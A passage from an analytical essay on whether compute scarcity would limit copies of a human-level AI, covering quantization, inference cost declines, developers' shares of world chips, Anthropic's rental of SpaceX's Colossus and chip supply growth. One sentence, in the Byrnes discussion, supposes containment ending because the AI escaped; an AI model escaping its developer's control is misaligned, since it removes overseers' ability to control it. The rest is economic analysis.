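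In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less on several benchmarks.

### Lower precision and fuller machines

Developers often train a model with each parameter stored in 16 bits, then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to run it. This is called quantization. Four bits allow only 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can store each one as a whole number from −8 to 7 and keep a single scale of 0.1 for the group. A parameter of 0.34 becomes 3, which the chip multiplies by the scale to get 0.3. The error is never more than 0.05, and because some errors are positive and others negative, they partly cancel when the chip adds up thousands of products.

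The gain in copies follows from the memory formula, (M − W) ÷ K. Take a machine with 2,400 gigabytes of fast memory, a model with a trillion parameters, and a cache of 5 gigabytes for each copy:

- At 16 bits, the parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes and 80 copies fit in the rest.
- At 8 bits, they take up 1,000 gigabytes and 280 copies fit.
- At 4 bits, they take up 500 gigabytes and 380 copies fit.

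The first halving of the precision multiplies the number of copies by 3.5, but the second multiplies it by less than 1.4 because the caches by then fill most of the memory. Halving the precision of the caches as well would raise the number of copies to 760.

Serving many requests at once can save even more. Tom's Hardware explains that the matrix multiplication behind language models benefits from handling many requests in a batch. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With five requests in progress, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929, or 32 for each user. Total output rose 61-fold while each user's speed fell to a fifth. Users also waited longer for a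 reply to begin. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds in the light test and within 9.2 seconds in the heavy one.

A machine that seems to have room for only one copy of a human-level system could probably run hundreds, because the copies share one set of parameters. At 32 tokens a second, each copy would still run nearly four times as fast as Epoch AI assumed humans think.

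The software that schedules all this keeps improving too. *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* (Hart, 2026) reports that Nvidia's serving software cut the cost of a million tokens from the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 11 cents to 2 cents within two months of launch. The company doubleAI used its code optimizer, Maxwell, on another open model running on Nvidia's B200 chips. According to doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the result had three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used free serving program. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and a leading developer has probably made many of these improvements already. But Maxwell's result suggests that AI systems can find such savings themselves, so a developer with only one copy of a human-level system would have good reason to start it on this task.

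### The falling cost of a given score

Analysts measure the combined effect of these methods by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) took five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each at different dates. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year (0.53^4 ≈ 0.08). The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), gives this as the pace since 2023.

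Their main example is the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. That is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

The pace also depends on the task and on how long ago the performance level was first reached. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of a newly reached level falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

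Earlier measurements varied even more. Epoch AI had found prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

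These are changes in cost, but an owner with a fixed stock of chips needs to save compute. Roodman and Bye describe the decline as six times faster than the decline in the cost of compute itself. If they are comparing exponential rates, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper each year. That leaves a factor of about 8.5 for everything else, including better software, thinner profit margins and chips designed for inference. Nils Lehr, in a comment on the article, noted that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so some of the decline may be a subsidy to users, which would not free any chips.

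### From one copy to thousands

Suppose that one copy of a human-level system needs all of its owner's chips on the first day. If better software cuts the compute needed per copy 4-fold in a year, the same chips can run two copies after six months and four after a year. With a 13-fold cut, they can run two copies after a little more than three months and 13 after a year.

Thirteenfold is a generous assumption, for the reasons just given. Fourfold is a more cautious one, close to the rate at which costs fall once a performance level is two years old. The table also shows what happens if the owner's stock of chips doubles every nine months.

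| Copies after | More chips only | 4-fold savings, same chips | 13-fold savings, same chips | 4-fold savings and more chips | 13-fold savings and more chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 years | 6 | 16 | 169 | 101 | 1,073 |
| 3 years | 16 | 64 | 2,197 | 1,024 | 35,152 |

With more chips alone, the owner has 16 copies after three years, the slow growth expected under the scarcity argument. If better software also cuts the compute each copy needs fourfold every year, the owner has about a thousand copies, comparable to the research staff of a large company. The last column counts some hardware gains twice, because the 13-fold figure already includes some benefit from better and cheaper hardware.

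The same rates apply to a system that can run in many copies but needs far too many tokens. If human-level work took a hundred times the compute per task that Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of 7 million workers, efficiency gains of 4-fold a year would make up the difference in about 40 months, and gains of 13-fold a year would do so in about 22. This kind of scarcity would last about as long as it takes to build a large data center or a chip factory.

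### Agent capacity and chip capacity

New chips also run agents better than you would expect from their arithmetic speed. Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold a year. Compute grew 2.6-fold a year, so the average unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

*More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) reports that fast memory per chip rose only about 3 percent between Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin platforms, while the number of agent tokens per dollar rose by up to 30 times, so memory capacity alone does not explain the gain. Elmeleegy's explanation is that Nvidia designs the chips, the links between them and the software together, so the system can keep idle data in slower memory and bring it back just before a chip needs it. That explanation is reasonable, though Elmeleegy works for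 Nvidia and "up to" marks the most favorable case.

A developer gets the hardware part of this gain only by buying new machines, so it doesn't help a project with a fixed stock of chips or add to a software intelligence explosion. But it does mean that FLOP/s has recently understated how quickly new hardware relieves a shortage of copies. The columns with additional chips in the table above assume growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so their figures are too low if agent capacity is the better measure.

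### Train once, deploy many

An employer has to train every new worker, but an AI developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the total compute more than doubles the output.

Suppose that a developer splits its compute between training, T, and running copies, R. Doubling R doubles the number of copies, and if the model stayed the same, output would double too. But the developer has also doubled T, so each copy now runs a better model, or one that does the same work with less compute. In symbols, output is proportional to

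R × T^a

where a measures how much additional training raises the output of each unit of running compute. Doubling both T and R multiplies output by 2^(1+a), which is more than 2 whenever a is above zero. The returns to training can diminish steeply without changing this result. If a is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, twice the compute gives about 2.5 times the output, and the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chips becomes about 3.3-fold growth in output.

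So even if hardware progress limited AI progress, AI could still improve somewhat faster than hardware. The formula also implies that dividing compute lowers total output. If two developers each have half the chips, each has to train its own model, and when *a* is 0.3, their combined output is 19 percent lower than that of one developer with all the chips.

The argument assumes that nothing else is limiting output. A developer that doubles its compute might have too little useful work for the extra copies, or the copies might all be waiting for the same data or the same human decision. Output would then rise by less than the formula gives, and possibly by less than double. Better software also doesn't make chips cheaper. If every chip produces more, developers will want more of them, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply.

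### What the savings leave out

The cost declines above are for a fixed level of ability. They make last year's best model cheap, but this year's best model does not necessarily cost less to run, because developers tend to spend their savings on making models better. Much of the recent progress has come from letting models reason for longer, which raises the compute needed for each task.

How much these software gains matter depends on what an intelligence explosion requires. If a system that equals a good human researcher is enough, the constraint eases every year as that system takes less compute to run. If each round of progress takes a better researcher than the last, the developer will always want to run its newest and most compute-intensive model, and it will have too few copies of that model even if it can run many copies of older ones.

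Developers can ease the compute shortage by giving routine work to cheap models and saving the most capable ones for hard decisions. Epoch AI projects that the same memory could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on a cheap model as on the most capable ones.

A more serious doubt is whether savings on benchmarks carry over to open-ended work. Benchmark questions are short, and a program can check the answers. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a set performance level, not the average price of AI. A reader of Roodman and Bye argued that people also pay for retries, checking, and someone to approve the result before it affects anything real. This reader expected the full cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

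The cost of checking a model's work can determine which model is cheaper to use. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt at a task and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while another costs 10 cents and succeeds 20 percent of the time. If checking each attempt takes $20 of an expert's time, a success costs about $26 with the first model and about $100 with the second, nearly four times as much. If checking is free, a success costs $1.25 with the first model and 50 cents with the second.

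AI research contains both kinds of work. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, so cheap models can try thousands of variations. Judging whether a research direction is promising is much harder to automate, and testing the idea may take a lot of compute. None of the leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November 2026, despite their high benchmark scores, which suggests that the second kind of work is still a large share of an ordinary office job. The 4-fold column in the table therefore seems a better guide to the number of useful researchers than the 13-fold one, and even that may be optimistic for the work that is hardest to check.

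### How much room is left

Each of the methods above has a limit. A developer can halve 16-bit precision only four times before reaching a single bit, and models usually lose accuracy well before then. Batching stops helping once the machine is at full capacity. A student model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, and no training method can make it hold more facts than fit in that space. Continued savings therefore depend on new ideas, and whether AI systems could find them without more compute for experiments is a separate dispute.

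Software may still have a lot of room to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that room at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a millionfold improvement at the low end), starting from the point at which AI can do all of AI research.

The argument starts from human learning. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, performs roughly 10^24 FLOP. If the first system able to take over AI research needed 10^28 FLOP of training, people would learn with a ten-thousandth of the compute, which would show that an efficiency gain of at least four orders of magnitude is physically possible. The rest of the estimated gain comes from the view that brains are far from the best possible learners. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts.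 People spend years on experiences that have no bearing on their work, and they cannot copy what a colleague has learned.

This estimate is an informed guess, since it relies on an uncertain figure for the brain's computing power and doesn't count what evolution built into the brain before birth. Still, if software can improve a millionfold, it would take more than five years to reach that limit at 13-fold a year and about ten years at 4-fold. A software limit is therefore unlikely to stop a developer in the first few years after human-level AI.

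The comparison with people is less encouraging about the compute needed to run a copy. At the pace of human thought, GPT-5 would use only 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the 10^15 that Epoch AI assumed for a brain. Even at 8 million tokens per working day, it would use no more than about a sixth of the brain's figure. GPT-5 cannot do everything a person can, but these numbers are not evidence that brains need less compute than models do. People do show that a mind can learn from very little data. A developer who reproduced that might train a model of the same size with far less compute, but still be unable to run more copies than before. If the developer instead achieved the millionfold saving in training compute while keeping the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would shrink a thousandfold, and a thousand copies would run on the chips that had held one.

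## Whether one developer could hold most of the world's compute

A developer can get more copies by taking chips from other users, as well as by improving its software. If it kept buying and renting chips for long enough, it might hold most of the world's supply, though no developer was close to that at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute for research, training and inference combined. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half in total. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI). Much of the rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements.

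### Where the estimates come from

Nobody publishes a record of who uses which chips, but OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI converts that power into compute. An H100 with its share of the server and networking equipment draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt powers about 690 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,210 with GB200s. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is 1.74 million H100-equivalents if its mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the rental prices of the time, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

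The figures for the other developers are less certain. Anthropic's starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves cloud customers, but outsiders can only guess DeepMind's share of the total. The split of Meta's compute between frontier AI and recommendation systems is also largely guesswork. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September, gives the following estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each as a share of 16 million H100-equivalents, the middle estimate of what was running worldwide.

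| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

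The world total is also uncertain, because chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share rises to between 14 and 15 percent. The five developers' combined share rises proportionally less, to about 47 percent, because the Google and Meta figures are based on chips purchased, so a longer delay lowers them too. Microsoft also uses its own machines to sell access to OpenAI's models. Counting that compute as OpenAI's could increase OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter and, with the six-month delay, bring the combined share to about half.

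### Owners, renters and the biggest data center

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, roughly twice the share that OpenAI used. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind.

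An owner and a renter would therefore face different obstacles to cornering compute. Google could reserve all its chips for DeepMind, but it would have to turn away paying customers and leave none for the advertising business that pays for the chips. A renter needs the consent of several owners, any of which may want its machines back when the contract allows. Anthropic seems to be spreading this risk. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cites Reuters, reports that Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over ten years, with the money going to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

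A single site holds far less compute than a developer does. The largest AI data center in late December 2025 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3 percent of the 16 million then running worldwide and about 40 percent of what Anthropic was using. The compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. That is only slightly faster than the world's total stock, which tripled in 2025. So no single site is on course to hold most of the world's compute, and a developer that wanted most of it would have to assemble it from dozens of sites.

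### How quickly the leaders are gaining

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the world's total. Anthropic has been catching up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

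Spending is an imperfect measure of compute because chip prices change. If prices held steady through 2026 and the world's stock of compute tripled again, those growth rates would raise Anthropic's share from 7 to 10 percent and leave OpenAI's at 11. Together they would have about 21 percent, up from 18. Forecasts of the two companies' power capacity suggest that both might quadruple their compute over the year, which would give them about 24 percent. Either way, their combined share is rising by a few percentage points a year.

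A few points a year compound into a great deal if the difference in growth rates lasts. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naive illustration, in which two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their chips every year while the world's stock triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five (Epoch AI rounds these to 40 and 80). The formula passes 100 percent a few months into the sixth year, so the trend cannot continue that long. The last column of the table below gives the rising share of each year's new chips that the two developers would have to take, assuming that nobody retires any old ones.

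| After | Share of all chips | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% | 30% |
| 2 years | 36% | 40% |
| 3 years | 47% | 53% |
| 4 years | 63% | 71% |
| 5 years | 84% | 95% |

By the fifth year the pair would be taking 19 of every 20 new chips in the world, leaving one for Google, Meta, every Chinese company and everyone else to share. That could happen only if nobody else was willing to match the prices they paid. The result also depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the two grew 10 percent faster than the world instead of 33 percent, their share would take more than seven years to double. Because the illustration combines two rival companies, neither would have half of the world's chips even at the end if they stayed level with each other.

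If the leaders did absorb most of the supply, they could no longer grow faster than the chip industry, because they would have few chips left to take over from others and would mostly have to wait for new ones. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centers, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double annually. This version of the scarcity argument does not depend on the size of any one copy.

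### How long a corner would last

Suppose a developer acquired every AI chip in existence and then stopped buying. If the world's stock tripled each year, as it did in 2025, the developer's share would fall below half in less than eight months, to a third after one year, and to a ninth after two. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the developer would have 40 percent after one year. Breakdowns and obsolescence would make its share fall slightly faster, because it would own all the oldest chips.

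To keep its position, the developer has to go on buying. If it takes a fraction f of all new chips while the stock triples annually, its share after t years is

f + (1 − f) ÷ 3^t

A developer that bought a quarter of the new chips would still hold half of the world's compute after one year, but only a third after two. In the long run its share approaches f, the fraction of new chips it buys, regardless of its starting share. Securing future chip production therefore matters more to a would-be monopolist than owning existing chips. In most commodity markets a hoarder can hope to hold a large stock for years, but a year's production of compute is about twice as large as everything made before it.

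Eight months may be long enough, though. If software improves as fast as some forecasters expect once AI does the research, a developer with most of the world's chips for half a year could end up with much better systems than anyone else. It would then have more money to spend on the next round of chips. Cornering compute would be worthwhile mainly to someone who expected an intelligence explosion to start soon, and such a buyer would also be willing to pay extremely high prices.

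### Outbidding every other customer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a developer with human-level AI would get most of the world's chips through ordinary market transactions, without needing a plan to corner the market. He was responding to an estimate of how many copies of the first human-level system could run. Like several of the counts described earlier, that estimate assumed the copies would run only on the chips used to train the system. Byrnes thought the number that could run on most of the world's compute was more relevant.

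He imagines one company whose AIs can replace a highly skilled person in any remote job, and another company that rents out servers. The AI company can turn each hour of server time into skilled labour and sell it. Nobody else can get as much value from a server, so the AI company outbids every other customer and uses the revenue to rent more servers, until no chips are left to rent.

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour, other customers won't pay more than $4, and one chip runs one AI worker whose output sells for $30 an hour. The developer can outbid them by offering $10, and each hour of sales then pays for three hours of chip time, so its fleet could grow as quickly as tripling each time its customers pay their bills. Renting all 16 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $190 billion at about $1.34 an hour, the price Epoch AI estimates Meta was paying for long contracts in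 late 2025. That is less than four times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, although anyone who tried to rent everything would drive the price far above $1.34.

The argument shows that most of the world's compute would end up running human-level AI, but not that one developer would control it. Byrnes considers a case in which two companies can both build such systems and bid against each other for a server company's machines, which run human-level AI whichever company wins. The price of chips would rise until most of the profit went to the chips' owners. With two or three such developers, the bidding would price out ordinary customers but do little to price out rival developers.

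Other participants thought he was overlooking the early months. One replied that the developer's revenue depends on customers deciding to buy, and that most of them are ordinary firms that have never employed an AI before. The server company also cannot offer machines it has already promised to someone else. In the first round of purchases, all the usual customers would still be bidding, so only a small fraction of the world's additional compute would go to human-level AI. This participant granted that even that fraction might enormously increase the number of copies. Defenders of the original estimate agreed that long contracts would tie up some of the supply. They expected the developer's access to grow, but said it was not obvious how fast.

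They also raised the possibility of government control. A state that built human-level AI might run it only on its own secured machines, instead of rented servers, to prevent theft. Byrnes answered "We should be so lucky!" and expected such containment to last a few months at most. He said it could end if the AI escaped, someone leaked or stole the code, another company invented the same thing, or the developer made enough money to rent everything. He accepted that some time might pass before any of these happened, but doubted that anything the developer did in that time would change what came after.

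These replies mostly delay the outcome. Long contracts are probably a weaker obstacle than they look, because a company that has reserved chips for six years can sublet them if an AI developer offers several times what it pays. Slow customers are a more serious problem, since the developer's bids depend on selling the work of millions of workers, and the price of that work falls as more of it reaches the market. A developer could avoid this problem by raising money from investors against future sales, or by using the copies for its own research, where it is the only customer. But it would then have to fund its bids from existing wealth, which would limit it more than Byrnes's self-financing loop.

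A milder version of Byrnes's scenario was already under way in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. Epoch AI considers these two companies the most likely cause of the tight chip supply in early 2026. Both were turning compute into revenue faster than most other users could, even though their systems were well short of replacing a skilled employee. Their combined share of the world's compute still rose only gradually.

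### Anthropic's rental of Colossus

The clearest case of a developer taking over a rival's chips began on May 6, 2026. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that day that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceXAI had built it to develop its own model, Grok. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 280,000 H100s, close to half of the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and a little under 2 percent of the world's.

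Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came online. So Anthropic was due to get the use of a rival's flagship machine within about two months, far sooner than it could have built one. Anthropic was also willing to buy from someone openly hostile to it. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts Musk's public attacks on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but the arrangement kept growing.

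*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced that growth through both companies' filings. By June the deal covered part of a second site, Colossus II, and about 325,000 chips. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once the last of the capacity arrived, which it expected in December. That comes to about $37 billion a year, nearly the annual rate of Anthropic's entire compute spending in the third quarter.

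Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented out the chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, because of delays on the links and mismatched chips, and could not make it work for Grok. If so, Anthropic got a bargain on chips that SpaceX could not use. This explains the first contract better than the later ones, which extended to Colossus II. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting out AI compute, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Musk warned that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI. This is close to Byrnes's prediction that a chip owner with its own AI business will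 still earn more by renting to a developer whose models sell better.

The terms are a poor basis for cornering the market, however. After fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have all of its machines back by the end of May. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models. The shortage might not last. After reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the compute back but that he suspected the opposite would happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report.

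The rental gave Anthropic a large amount of compute for a year or more, but SpaceXAI remained a competitor and gained the money to build a bigger machine. In May, SpaceXAI was planning to expand Colossus II to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the company had used in total five months earlier.

### Whether holding the chips would stop rivals

To prevent anyone else from building a comparable system, a developer would need to hold nearly all of the world's compute, because even a very large share would leave rivals with a lot of hardware. If one developer had held 80 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025, the other 20 percent would have been 3.2 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic were using together. If it had held 95 percent, the remainder would still have exceeded what SpaceXAI was using. Epoch AI notes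 that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

A developer with 80 percent of the world's compute could still pull away from the rest. If research speeds up with the number of copies and experiments, rivals with a few percent each would reach any given level later, and the gap might widen if the leader's systems were also finding better algorithms. The delay depends on how quickly the compute needed for that level falls. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present system in about 20 months if the requirement falls fourfold a year, or 11 months if it falls 13-fold. By then the leader will have better systems, but the rival will also have human-level AI, so the leader will have lost the monopoly that cornering compute was supposed to secure.

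The companies best placed to resist are those that already own chips. Google designs its own and had about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting those not yet installed. Amazon makes the chips that fill New Carlisle, and Huawei makes chips in China. A developer that outbids its rivals can rent only what the owners choose to offer, and an owner that believed it could build human-level AI itself would have good reason to refuse. SpaceX chose to rent out its chips, as Google does with part of its fleet. But both did so when a few billion dollars a month was at stake, and they might choose differently if they thought the tenant was about to take over most of the economy's office work.

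Open-weight models also weaken a corner on compute, because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back by buying chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the leading closed models could do in cybersecurity six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other skills, and a developer whose AIs were speeding up its research might lengthen it. A leak or theft of the leader's own parameters would eliminate the lag. Byrnes expects that if the means of running human-level AI got onto the internet, people all over the world would run it immediately.

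If one developer held most of the world's compute, its rivals could run fewer copies of an AI, but even a small share of the world's chips might support many. One percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025 was 160,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI was based on 480,000, so at the same rate one percent of the world's compute could support more than 2 million. If human-level work took a hundred times as many tokens, that number would fall to about 23,000, and having so few chips would be a real handicap. Scarcity therefore protects the leader most when each copy needs a lot of compute, but the leader can also run fewer copies in that case.

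Governments can limit a developer's access to compute in ways that a buyer can't. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls hold back Chinese developers no matter how much they are willing to pay. But they don't help one American developer get ahead of another, and they give Chinese firms a stronger reason to design and make their own chips, which no American company could then buy up.

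Competition law works against a would-be monopolist, but slowly. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out its rivals, and hoarding chips to leave them idle would be an obvious target. Outbidding others for chips and then using them is much harder to condemn, since it looks like ordinary competition. The cases also take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won its ruling on liability in August 2024. In that time, with the world's stock of chips tripling every year, a developer that began with all of them and bought no more would have fallen below 2 percent of the total. Merger review is quicker. Nvidia dropped its purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, about two months after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it. So regulators could probably stop a developer from buying a large cloud company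 or a chipmaker, but a developer that only signs rental contracts might never trigger a review.

A government could also concentrate compute in one project. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so the US government would need only a few companies to cooperate to direct most of it to a single project, and in an emergency it might act without their consent. The project would not have to outbid anyone or find customers for its AI workers. This seems more likely than any purchase to give one developer most of the world's chips within months, although the owners' existing customers, many of them abroad, would suddenly lose their service.

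## How fast the supply of AI chips is growing and what limits it

The world's supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as factories make new ones, and that pace determines how long a developer with too few chips has to wait for more. Growth has slowed since 2023 but is still extremely fast. It will probably slow again before 2030 unless AI makes the world economy much larger.

### Counting chips from company accounts

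Nobody publishes the size of the installed stock of AI chips or how many chips makers sell each quarter or year. Epoch AI estimates the number sold from company accounts, then adds up these estimates to approximate the stock.

Epoch AI notes that the number of chips sold is simplest to estimate for Nvidia, which reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Researchers split this kind of revenue among chip models, using what the company tells investors, and then divide each model's share by its estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion to the B300, at roughly $43,000 a chip, which gives 541,000 chips. Each performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

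Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a range for each chip and quarter that usually spans a factor of about two. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia's chips and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. The count includes retired chips, but this matters little because most of the world's compute is less than two years old.

Installation delays matter more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to "within weeks". Chipmakers may also record a sale before the chips reach a data center. For these reasons, only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation.

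Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If so, makers sold about 13.3 million H100-equivalents that year. In general, the stock grows in a year by a factor of

1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

In 2025, the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 13.3 ÷ 6.7, or about 3. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, makers will sell about 33 million, and the stock will grow by a factor of 1 + 33 ÷ 20, or about 2.7. If additions keep growing at that rate, the factor will fall to about 2.6 the following year and continue to approach 2.5. So the stock can grow more slowly each year even while additions grow at a constant rate. Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in compute over a year fits this pattern.

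### Why older headlines gave seven months

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT.

Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI reported a doubling time of seven months, or growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent range from 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted one exponential trend to all quarterly sales since 2022, so its estimate falls between the fast growth of 2023 and the slower growth of the years that followed. A little of the apparent growth also comes from adding Amazon, AMD and Huawei to the count, because their data begin only in 2024.

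A two-month difference in doubling time has a large effect over five years: growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies additions by about 390, compared with 98 for growth of 2.5-fold a year.

The slowdown may not be over. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had continued to fall since 2024, but the decline was not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between products, since Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. By contrast, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and they were more powerful on average. But a single quarter in which a company switches to a better chip is weak evidence about the yearly growth rate.

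Growth of 2.5-fold is close to the longer trend. Epoch AI had estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Growth in 2023 departed from this trend and needs a separate explanation.

### Factories and chipmaking machines

An AI chip starts as a pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced wafers. It prints their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

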